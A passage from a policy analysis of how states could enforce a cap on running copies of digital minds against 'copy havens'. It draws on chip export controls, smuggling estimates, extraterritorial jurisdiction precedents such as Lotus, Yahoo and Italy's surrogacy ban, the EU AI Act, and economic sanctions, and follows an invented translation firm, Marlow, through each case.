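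Ownership of AI computers is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, so if the United States joined a cap, it could order them to obey the cap in their foreign data centres as well.

Production is even more concentrated. MUFG puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips at over 80%. Nvidia is American, as is Google, one of its main competitors. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced chips, and 何 notes that nearly all of them also go through packaging in Taiwan, the step that joins a processor to its memory. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with very short wavelengths of light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands could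 therefore cut a small country off from new high-end chips, at least through legal channels.

Computing power may spread beyond the United States, China and Europe. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that other countries will hold about 11% of it by the end of the decade. Developers in those countries have announced almost 24 gigawatts of very large sites, including 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates. They may never build some of these, but one gigawatt is ten times the capacity of the site considered here.

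### What a chip shortage did to China

China has abundant electricity and builds fast, so it shows the effect of a shortage of good chips alone. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove, and concluded that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI computers. Three of the four are operating, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power now in use at 170 megawatts, allowing for partly empty racks.

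Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time, which gave an estimate of about 113,000 chips. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common unit for comparing AI chips. Nobody counted the chips directly, so the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye blame American export controls for Huawei's weaker and less efficient chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about 0.76 times as powerful as an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5 times as powerful.

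A small state under the same controls would do much worse, because it has no chipmaker like Huawei. But how far Horinger lags behind Colossus 2 matters less for a cap than for the race to build the best AI. Training a leading model can take a huge number of chips working closely together, but copies of a finished mind can run separately, on ordinary-sized sites in several countries. A haven needs only enough chips for the copies that other states forbid. If each copy needed one H100, Horinger could already run 81,000 copies.

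### How American law reaches foreign chips

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip, a factory in Malaysia puts it into a server, and a company in a haven buys the server. The chip may never have entered the United States, but American export law can still apply to it through the foreign direct product rule. For AI chips, this depends on whether the chip is powerful enough to be restricted, and whether its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory that depends on equipment derived from them. Almost every advanced chip factory depends on such equipment. A manufacturer that ignored the rule could face penalties and lose access to tools it can't easily replace.

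The rule gives the United States authority over a sale, but the seller needs a licence only for certain buyers, uses and destinations. The current list dates from 19 November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced new controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to three existing groups of countries, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. In those five countries, buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the seller must report the sale.

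BIS also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. So a haven that isn't on the list can generally still buy chips without a licence. Capping states would need the United States to add the haven to the list, as it has just done with five countries at once.

### How many chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, despite these controls, smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

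The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each is likely to have sold, and gives about 700,000. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10% to 80%. Many of the allegations have also not been proven in court. The largest case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

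Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 and estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The customs codes also cover ordinary servers, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman argue that prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit point to AI hardware.

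A haven that wanted 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 15% of the computing power that smugglers probably brought into China by 2025. China's government doesn't forbid the resale of restricted chips, and a haven's government could allow it too, so sellers and shippers would have to be caught in other countries. But a small country would find it harder than China to hide its purchases, because billions of dollars of servers would stand out in its trade figures. Capping states could respond by restricting the countries the servers came through.

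The suppliers' reaction to the November rule suggests this can work quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. If these reports are right, legitimate buyers lost their orders too. A campaign against copy havens could likewise block orders from neighbouring countries that hosted no copies.

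### Renting chips in another country

A customer can also rent time on restricted chips in a data centre abroad, without importing them. American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to do this when Epoch AI reported on smuggling in April 2026, and its estimate excludes rented chips. According to BIS (2026), the November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping the hardware.

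According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep serving these customers.

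This is close to what states with a cap per owner would want, because it depends on who rents the chips as well as where they are. If those states adopted a similar limit, Marlow, the invented translation firm, would exceed it by renting one H100 for each of its 900 forbidden copies. Marlow might avoid the limit by splitting the copies between two unconnected data centres, unless officials added up its use across all of them.

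BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027 and could change it. Nanos and colleagues point out that, under the rule, Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, though Congress is considering further legislation.

A more basic difficulty is that chip controls restrict all computing, not just digital minds. The same chips could run forbidden copies or a hospital's diagnostic software. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses ways to verify a chip's location, which could help catch smugglers but would not show what the chip was running. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like the identity checks banks run on customers. Without similar checks in a haven, capping states would have to deny it chips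 for every purpose.

### How many copies 100 megawatts could run

The number of copies a site can run depends on how much power each one needs, and nobody knows this yet. Caviola and Saad assume that a copy needs 10^15 operations per second. An H100 can perform about twice as many simple operations at its peak, so it can run one copy if real programs achieve half the peak. This estimate assumes that each copy then needs 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server's power, and runs all day.

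On these assumptions, a 100-megawatt site would run 100,000 copies. With chips like those at Horinger, which need about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, it would run about 48,000. Building the site at Horinger's cost per megawatt would take about $3.8 billion, and a small haven would probably need foreign investors to pay for it.

Now suppose that the power needed per copy halves every year, through better chips and better software.

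| Years from now | Power per copy | Copies on 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 watts | 100,000 |
| 3 | 125 watts | 800,000 |
| 5 | 31 watts | 3.2 million |
| 7 | 8 watts | 12.8 million |
| 10 | 1 watt | 102 million |

Halving every year for a decade would be very fast. A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a copy would need less than that from the sixth year. Recent progress makes that pace believable for a year or two. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much useful work, mainly because newer chips have better memory and connections. This doesn't measure energy use, but each generation of chips also tends to do more calculations per watt.

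Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. At 1 kilowatt each, 300 million minds would need 300 gigawatts, more than twelve times the 24 gigawatts in Europe 2031's list of very large sites. If the power needed per mind halved every year for five years, they would need about 9 gigawatts. Shiller's estimate is therefore hard to reconcile with a constant kilowatt per mind, but it fits the table reasonably well.

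Another possible explanation is that Shiller counts every virtual friend as a mind, even though most of them may be idle at any moment. If each friend talked for an hour a day and the conversations were spread evenly, the site could host 2.4 million friends today while running only 100,000 at a time. A kilowatt may be a fair guess for an emulation or a full-time worker but far too high for a companion.

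### When chips stop holding a haven back

At first, access to chips would greatly limit a small haven. To run 100,000 copies, it would need 100,000 H100s or about 40,000 of the newer B200s. If states with caps controlled the chip supply, they could probably keep the haven well below those numbers, though it might smuggle in some of the chips.

An embargo would restrain the haven less over time, because even without another chip it could run more copies by improving its software. Suppose that the cost of running a copy halves each year, and that software and hardware contribute equally. Better software alone would then let the same chips run about 1.4 times as many copies each year. After ten years, a haven that started with 100,000 copies could run 3.2 million on its original chips, or about 1.9 million if 5% of the chips failed each year. With the latest chips, the same site could run more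 than 50 times as many. The embargo would therefore have prevented about 100 million copies, but the haven would still host 19 times as many as when the embargo began.

It therefore matters a lot whether capping states act before a haven has stockpiled chips. Chips already in the country are hard to get back, and a haven that expected an embargo would have reason to buy early. Second-hand chips would also become more useful as each copy needed less computing power, so officials would have to watch many more sellers.

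If power per copy fell to 1 watt, Marlow could run its 900 extra translators on a machine that used less electricity than a hairdryer. It might then hide them in its own office and not need a haven. A haven would mainly be useful to owners who wanted millions of copies, or who wanted to run them legally.

### States that make their own chips

An embargo can slow a state that makes its own chips, but it can't stop it from hosting copies. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. These are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, enough for about 690,000 copies if each needs one H100. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is reportedly preparing a large order of Huawei chips for a data centre of roughly 1 gigawatt, though it has not confirmed this (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*).

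Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Scarce chips and poor software would both raise the cost of each copy, but an owner whose copies earned enough would pay it.

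China might also supply chips to smaller havens. It has little reason to do so while its own companies are short of them, but the shortage could ease. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-speed memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. The United States could also ease the shortage by selling more chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warns that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would let China build AI data centres around the world.

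China could retaliate if capping states tried to tighten the controls on it. It has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials (Ruberry 2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*). A break in trade would probably hurt China more than the United States, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks. But a capping government might still decide that limiting foreign copies was not worth the disruption.

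The United States would be even harder to restrain. If it stayed outside the cap, the other states would have to persuade Taiwan and the Netherlands to withhold chips and machines from a country that both depend on for technology and military support. The other states would also lose the foreign direct product rule, because only the United States can enforce it. American companies could then sell chips to any haven that Washington tolerated.

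## Applying a cap to copies run abroad

A state that can't keep chips out of a haven can still make it a crime to use them there. Its parliament could forbid anyone to own more than ten running copies worldwide, without the haven's permission. Enforcing the law would be much harder than passing it, because the copies, the records and perhaps the owner would be in a country where running such copies is legal.

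States used to apply their laws to conduct outside their territory only in exceptional cases. The United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) explains that such extraterritorial law has become increasingly common, partly because more people cross borders and more companies operate in several countries.

### Making law, trying cases and enforcing judgments

Suppose Canada makes it a crime for Canadians to own an eleventh copy in Iceland. Its parliament needs the power to make laws about conduct in Iceland, and a Canadian court needs the power to try the owner. Someone must then enforce the judgment by jailing the owner, seizing property or switching off the copy. Enforcement is the most limited of these powers, because Canadian police can't enter an Icelandic data centre without Iceland's consent.

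The classic ruling on the difference between making law for conduct abroad and enforcing it there came after the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing several Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, the Turkish authorities arrested and convicted the French officer who had been on watch. France protested, but the Permanent Court of International Justice found that Turkey had broken no rule of international law. The court held that states have wide freedom to make law for conduct abroad but may not use their power on another state's territory without permission, so Turkey could punish the officer only because the ship had come to Istanbul. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions, but the distinction still holds.

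A state can also have the power to make such a law and not use it. In May 1968 a ship was working on a buoy near Sealand, the platform that later hosted HavenCo, when Roy Bates's son Michael fired a pistol across its bow. British prosecutors charged father and son under the Firearms Act, and the court decided that it had no jurisdiction. Grimmelmann shows that the ruling, *R v Bates*, was much narrower than the proof of independence that Sealand's supporters sometimes take it to be. The judge said that Parliament could make it a crime for a British subject to carry a gun with intent to endanger life in Istanbul or Buenos Aires. Parliament had already made murder, bigamy and treason crimes wherever a British subject committed them, but it hadn't done the same with firearms offences.

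If the statute says only that nobody may run more than ten copies, a judge might well assume that the cap doesn't apply to copies run abroad. One clear sentence in the statute stating that it does would fix this.

The Post Office had trouble enforcing the law against Bates, and no statutory wording could have fixed that. It had won a case against him for illegal broadcasting from an earlier fort, and he had lost his appeal. It then spent many months trying to collect its legal costs from him, with little success.

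### Accepted grounds for law beyond the border

A state normally needs some connection to conduct abroad before other states will accept its law. There are five main grounds:

- **Territory:** The state may regulate whatever happens inside its borders, including one part of a scheme that is mostly foreign.
- **Effects:** It may regulate conduct abroad that has, or aims to have, a substantial effect at home.
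- **Nationality:** It may regulate its own citizens, and companies formed under its law, wherever they are.
- **Protection of the state:** It may punish foreigners abroad for attacks on its basic functions, such as forging its currency.
- **Universal crimes:** Any state may try a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, whoever committed them and wherever they did it.

The table applies these grounds to four people or firms that might be involved with copies in a haven.

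| Ground | Citizen who travels to be copied | Company with a haven subsidiary | Haven copy that sells work to customers at home | Haven national with no tie to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Only for steps taken at home, such as paying | Yes, for what the parent does at home | Yes, for the sale | No |
| Effects | Weak, unless the copies work for people at home | Only for copies that serve the home market | Yes, if the effect is substantial | Very weak |
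| Nationality | Yes | Yes for the parent, no for the subsidiary | No | No |
| Protection of the state | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Universal crimes | No | No | No | No |

Protection of the state might apply if someone abroad made thousands of copies to vote fraudulently in the capping state's elections, but it wouldn't apply to a translator's eleventh copy.

Some states also claim jurisdiction when the victim of a crime abroad is one of their citizens. A state that treated copies of its citizens as citizens could use this basis for jurisdiction, but that basis would justify a law against abusing the copies more easily than a law against running them.

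### A citizen who travels to be copied

An Italian upload might live on a server in Milan under a cap that allows her no copies. She could send herself to a haven, where a company makes nine copies of her and puts them to work, and then come home. Italy could punish her because she is an Italian national. If a human travelled to the haven to be uploaded and copied, only the uploads would be left to punish, because in Hanson's account of uploading the scan takes the brain apart.

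The closest existing parallel is a ban on surrogacy, in which a woman carries a pregnancy for people who then become the child's parents. Like a ban on copying, it forbids a way of creating a new person, and people can avoid it by travelling. Italy outlawed surrogacy at home in 2004. In October 2024 its Senate voted to extend the ban to couples who seek surrogacy abroad, despite warnings that this would harm children's rights, according to Fortune's *Italy outlaws surrogacy for citizens abroad* (2024). Intended parents can face up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €1 million, according to Solicitors Journal's *After US ruling, Italy's ban on overseas surrogacy targets same-sex couples*.

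Italy's new surrogacy law applies to Italian citizens, so its legal basis is nationality. Surrogacy is therefore not legally a "universal crime", though Italian politicians call it one. The law doesn't cover two Canadians who hire a surrogate in Canada, even if they later visit Italy. It also seems to miss a foreigner who lives in Milan and travels abroad for surrogacy, and a cap with the same wording would miss foreign residents too.

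The law is unusually strict towards the people it covers. Verfassungsblog's *Towards Universal Criminalisation* (2024) describes the prosecution of citizens as unconditional, whereas Italian prosecutors ordinarily must meet extra requirements, such as a request from the justice minister, before pursuing a citizen for a lesser crime committed abroad. Prosperi (2026), in *Open Reflections Starting From the New Regulation on Surrogacy (Law No. 169/2024)*, defends the law as fully compatible with the constitution's protection of human dignity, but the lawyers writing in Solicitors Journal found that it left many questions unanswered. In November 2024, over 50 couples were preparing to challenge it, according to ANSA's *Over 50 couples to appeal agst surrogacy universal crime* (2024).

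Many couples go abroad for surrogacy. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Maternita' surrogata, da Lituania a Polonia, come si comportano i Paesi Ue* lists nine EU countries that explicitly prohibit surrogacy contracts, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. It also cites an estimate that surrogates in Ukraine bear 2,000 to 2,500 children a year, about 90% of them for foreign couples. Not all of these couples were escaping a ban, and some probably came for the price, since surrogacy costs $100,000 to $200,000 in the United States and far less in Ukraine.

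It is unclear whether Italy's law has reduced this travel. Two years after it passed, there seems to be no widely reported conviction and no good measurement of how many couples it has deterred. Even if fewer Italians go to Ukraine, the law may not be the reason, because the Russian invasion has made the paperwork there extremely complicated.

Turkey has also restricted travel for donor eggs, donor sperm and surrogacy since 2010. Its rules cover both patients and the Turkish clinics that refer them abroad. The rules on clinics are probably easier to enforce, because a clinic has premises, records and a licence to lose. A state with a cap could similarly act against local agents who arranged copying trips. Good evidence on deterrence is lacking here too.

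Surrogacy should be easier to detect than copying, because the parents usually bring the child home and need documents for it. Two men who return with a newborn can hardly hide how they became parents. In BioNews' *Italy faces backlash over surrogacy and LGBTQ families*, the anthropologist Corinna Guerzoni says the law strikes at the openness of Italian same-sex families. Some may now keep quiet about surrogacy to avoid prosecution. The upload's nine copies don't have to come home or apply for anything, so officials in Milan might know only that she had taken a trip.

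If she received the copies' earnings, the payments could expose her, but the fine might still be too small to deter her. Suppose the copies earn her €15,000 each, or €135,000 in total, per year, and she has a 10% chance of being caught and fined €1 million. The expected fine is €100,000, less than she makes in the first year. The prison sentence might deter her more than the fine.

The nine copies would keep running even if she were convicted. A court could order her to have them switched off if she still controlled them. But they would have been separate people from the moment they diverged from her, and the haven might treat them as such. A law like Italy's would help enforce a cap on numbers mainly if it deterred people from travelling to the haven.

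### A company with a subsidiary in the haven

Marlow, the invented translation firm, is capped at 100 copies at home, but it could set up a subsidiary in the haven to run the other 900. The subsidiary would legally be a separate company with the haven's nationality, so Marlow's home state would have little basis for regulating it directly. The home state could still forbid Marlow to own or control more than 100 copies worldwide, directly or through other companies.

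A home court could enforce this against Marlow because its directors live nearby and control the copies in the haven. It could have enforced an order against HavenCo's corporate customers in the same way.

The directors might try to give up that control in advance. In an American case Grimmelmann cites, the operators of a Ponzi scheme kept money in an offshore trust. The trust's terms removed them as trustees if a court ordered them to bring the money home, so that they could say they were unable to obey. The judges found that they still had control and upheld a contempt ruling against them. If Marlow's contract with its subsidiary had a similar clause, a court would probably treat it the same way, since Marlow would have chosen to make itself powerless.

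Marlow would be harder to blame if the haven's law prevented the shutdown, for example by recognising the copies as persons and treating switching them off as murder. The home court could still order Marlow to sell the subsidiary, and Marlow would then comply with its cap. But the 900 copies would keep running under a new owner, so leakage would be 100% even though the court had full authority over Marlow.

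Marlow might also move its headquarters and directors to the haven. On the earlier figures, it would earn $10 million a year more by running all 1,000 copies there and keeping its customers at home than by obeying the cap. If it left $15 million of property behind, the state could seize that once, and Marlow would recover the loss in 18 months. After that, its customers would be its only important tie to its old home.

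### Copies that sell their work to customers at home

Once Marlow is a foreign company, the home state can no longer rely on nationality. It can still regulate sales on its territory, and it can argue that the copies abroad substantially affect translators' wages at home. The best-known precedent for using law in this way against an internet company is a French case against Yahoo. The facts here come from the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the later American dispute, *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme et l'Antisemitisme* (2006).

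In April 2000 two French organisations sued Yahoo in Paris because its American website carried auctions of Nazi objects, which French law prohibited. The site ran on servers in California and was aimed at Americans, but anyone in France could open it. The French court ordered Yahoo to block access to the auctions from France. Yahoo replied that no technology would let it comply fully. The court then asked three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of users in France from their internet addresses. Two of them thought that also asking users their nationality could raise this to nearly 90% for the auctions.

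In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply or face a penalty of 100,000 francs a day, about €5.6 million a year. The court never imposed the penalty. Early in 2001 Yahoo banned most such items from its American auctions, though a judge later found a copy of *Mein Kampf* and some Nazi-era stamps and coins still on sale. The French organisations said they wouldn't seek the penalty if Yahoo maintained that level of compliance.

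Yahoo said it had changed its policy for independent reasons. Grimmelmann instead attributes the change to Yahoo's ties to France, where it had offices, earned substantial money from advertisements aimed at French users and had executives who liked to visit. The timing supports this view but doesn't prove it. The French orders had little force in the United States. A district judge ruled in 2001 that American courts couldn't enforce them without violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment and dismissed the case, but the six of eleven judges who voted to dismiss relied on procedural grounds and didn't decide whether the orders were enforceable.

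If Grimmelmann is right, the French court succeeded because Yahoo had something to lose in France. Marlow might have only its sales to lose there.

European lawmakers have since written this kind of reach into a law on AI. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers companies that put AI systems on the European market, wherever the companies are based. It also covers developers and professional users outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. *Recital 22* says this second rule is meant to keep companies from evading the Act. It gives an example very close to a copy haven, in which a European firm hires a foreign one to run a high-risk AI system abroad and send back only the results.

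The recital refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU, whereas the article refers to output that is used there. Suppose a Brazilian customer buys a translation from Marlow and later emails it to a colleague in Lyon. The article's wording seems to cover Marlow, but the recital suggests that it shouldn't, because Marlow never intended the translation for use in Europe. Judges can use a recital to interpret a law, but it can't override the law's text, so the point is open to argument. A cap would need a clearer rule, because a reseller could easily claim not to know where its customers would use the work.

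Under the Act, someone in Paris who talks for personal reasons to a companion run in a haven has no duties as a user, while the company that supplies the companion may have several. A cap could exempt private users in the same way if voters disliked the idea of prosecuting lonely people, but enforcers would then have to pursue the foreign supplier.

Only part of the Act is in operation so far. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains the position after amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026:

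| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on apps that make sexual images of real people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
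| Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The recital's outsourcing example concerns the high-risk duties, so nobody will know for at least a year how well regulators can enforce them against a foreign firm with no European presence. The ban on sexual-image apps could provide an earlier test. A large AI company will probably obey because it has offices and customers in Europe, but the developer of a small app may have no staff or property there.

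Even if perfectly enforced, such a rule would cover only the 600 Marlow copies that serve customers at home. Effects at home are a poor reason to limit the other 400, just as the French court had no reason to care what Yahoo sold to people in Texas. A state would need some other ground to limit those copies.

### A haven's own nationals

Suppose a citizen of the haven runs 1,000 copies of herself there and sells their work only to other countries without caps. She is not a national of any capping state and has no property or customers in one. Her copies might lower the world price of translation, and therefore wages in the capping states, but so do more graduates in India and better translation software. If such indirect effects were enough to give a state jurisdiction, any state could regulate almost any business in the world.

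Britain met a similar limit when it acted against pirate radio stations, which in the 1960s broadcast to British listeners from ships and forts at sea. A 1967 Act prohibited British citizens from taking part in broadcasts from the high seas and anyone in Britain from assisting them. It also banned advertising on the stations. Grimmelmann reports that this drove most of the pirates off the air, although Radio Caroline kept broadcasting from ships for another two decades. The Act would not have covered a station with a foreign crew and only foreign suppliers. European governments had a treaty to deal with such stations, but they were slow to ratify it.

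The pirates needed British listeners to attract British advertisers, so Parliament could cut off much of their income without boarding their ships. The haven national doesn't depend on the capping states in a similar way. The capping states could prosecute her only if running the copies were a universal crime, and states have reserved that category for acts that nearly all of them condemn, such as genocide. They are unlikely to extend it to running an eleventh copy.

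Governments might eventually agree to ban the torture of digital minds, if enough of them came to believe that such minds can suffer. A treaty could work like the UN convention against torture, which more than 170 states have joined. It requires them to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory, even for torture committed elsewhere. A similar treaty for digital minds would serve one purpose of a cap, preventing terrible lives, but it would not limit the number of copies, so a haven that treated its copies well could sign it and remain a haven.

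### Extradition, evidence and foreign objections

When a suspect is abroad, prosecutors usually ask the country they are in to extradite them. Most extradition agreements require the act to be a crime in both countries. A copy haven by definition permits the copies, so it would have legal grounds to refuse to extradite anyone for running them. Many countries also don't extradite their own citizens.

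Extradition would still work between capping states. An owner wanted in Canada might be safe in the haven but face arrest while changing planes in Germany, if Germany had the same cap. As more states adopted the cap, a wanted owner could safely visit fewer places. This might matter a lot to a rich investor with a family abroad, but an upload who had moved to the haven for good could ignore it.

Proving the crime would also be difficult. To convict someone of owning an eleventh copy, prosecutors would have to show that there are eleven, and the records are in the haven's data centre. The haven could refuse to share them for the same reason it refuses extradition. Prosecutors could look for evidence at home instead, such as payments, emails and invoices for far more work than ten translators could do. Former employees might talk, as might a copy that was unhappy with its owner and could get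 a message out. This evidence would probably be enough to catch Marlow, but not the upload from Milan if she left her copies' earnings abroad.

If a court convicted an absent owner and asked the haven's courts to collect the fine, they would almost certainly decline, since courts generally don't enforce another country's criminal penalties. The haven might also forbid its companies to obey foreign orders about copies. A great power outside the cap could retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over the minimum tax.

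Law alone can therefore reach a company that keeps its directors and property at home, and it has a fair chance of reaching a citizen who means to return, provided officials find out about the copies. It can stop a foreign firm's sales only if the firm has something within the state's reach, and it can do almost nothing about a haven national with no ties to the state. But each time a state increases the penalties on its own companies and citizens, it gives them a stronger reason to sell the subsidiary, move the headquarters or emigrate. The most determined owners would end up as haven residents whose only link to the capping state was the money its customers paid them.

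## Sanctions, payment blocking and exclusion from markets

If Marlow, the invented translation firm, moved everything it owned to a haven, its old home state could no longer jail its directors or seize its property. But Marlow's customers would still have to pay it, and their money would pass through banks and card companies that other governments can punish. A capping state could also pressure the haven's whole economy, or ban its own residents from buying the copies' work.

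### Why a foreign bank obeys

Primary sanctions prohibit a government's own residents from dealing with a target. Secondary sanctions punish outsiders who deal with it. If the United States had a cap, for example, it could use the threat of secondary sanctions to try to stop a bank in Singapore from handling payments for a haven's data centre.

1. The US Treasury puts the data centre's owner on a sanctions list. Americans may no longer trade with it, and American banks must freeze any of its money that they hold.
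2. This already affects many foreign payments. When two foreign banks exchange dollars, the money usually passes through an American bank, so American law applies to it. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.
3. The Treasury then threatens to close the American accounts of any foreign bank that handles a large payment for the data centre, even in another currency. This is the secondary sanction.
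4. The Singapore bank compares what it could lose with what the data centre pays it.

If the bank earns $2 million a year from the data centre and $400 million from business that needs its New York accounts, even a 1% chance each year of losing those accounts costs it an average of $4 million a year. It will probably drop the data centre without waiting for a formal warning. FATCA, the American law on foreign bank accounts, relies on a similar fear.

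The threat of being cut off from the US financial system fails against a bank that does little business there. In 2012 the United States cut off China's Bank of Kunlun for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun had hardly any American business, and it remained a main channel for trade between China and Iran. A haven could look for a similar bank or set one up.

Governments can also threaten whole countries with tariffs. In March 2025 the Trump administration announced a 25% tariff on goods from any country that imported Venezuelan oil, according to Chatham House. Capping states could likewise tax imports from countries whose firms hired a haven's copies, but this would start a trade dispute with each of those countries.

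### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known count of sanctions' successes, draws on 174 case studies and puts the success rate at about one in three. An earlier edition found 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or 34%, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. The researchers gave each case up to four points for how far the target gave way and up to four for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two. They counted a score of nine or more as a success, so a partial concession could qualify if sanctions had contributed substantially to it.

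The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the same 40 successes in 1997 and accepted only five, about 4% of the 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target gave in to a main demand and nothing else explained the concession better. He thought that force, or the threat of it, had settled 18 of the others. In another eight, the target had never made the concession, six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. Hufbauer later wrote in an essay for Cato Unbound that success is in the eye of the beholder. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that both camps cite the 34%, one because it was higher than sceptics had expected and the other to attack the method behind it.

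Pape's figure probably understates how well sanctions would work against copy havens. Pape left out trade disputes because their aim is commercial, and a dispute over a small state's hosting business might be closer to a trade dispute than to an attempt to stop a war. Sanctions also work more often when their goals are modest. In the 2007 edition, they succeeded in about half of the cases with modest goals but only about 30% of those with ambitious ones. Closing a data centre is a modest demand for a country with many other industries, but an ambitious one for an island that depends on the centre's fees.

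All these counts may miss the easiest successes, because a government that expects sanctions to hurt may give in to the threat, and a list of imposed sanctions would omit that case. A newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, therefore includes threats among its 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2025) review research using the Global Sanctions Data Base, which they call the most comprehensive source. That database's success ratings are based largely on what governments and the press announced, and governments that impose sanctions have a reason to say they worked.

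None of these datasets contains anything like a copy haven, so they are better evidence that sanctions often fail than that a particular haven would have a one-in-three chance of yielding. Sabatini and Isard (2025) add that sanctions have become harder to enforce as more governments impose their own, because banks and companies must follow several lists at once. Capping states could reduce this problem by agreeing on a single list.

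### What grey-listing costs a country

A public warning can also lead banks to stop doing business with a country. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its grey list names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses in their controls against these crimes, and its blacklist names those that do not cooperate, such as Iran and North Korea. Grey-listing does not prohibit transactions, but a bank that deals with a listed country has to make more checks and may decide that the business is no longer worth the trouble.

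*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Kida and Paetzold (2021), estimates that a country's capital inflows fall by 7.6% of its quarterly GDP when it joins the grey list (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%). For a country with a GDP of $8 billion a year, the central estimate is $152 million a quarter. This is lost investment and lending, not lost income, so it can't be subtracted from the fees a haven earns.

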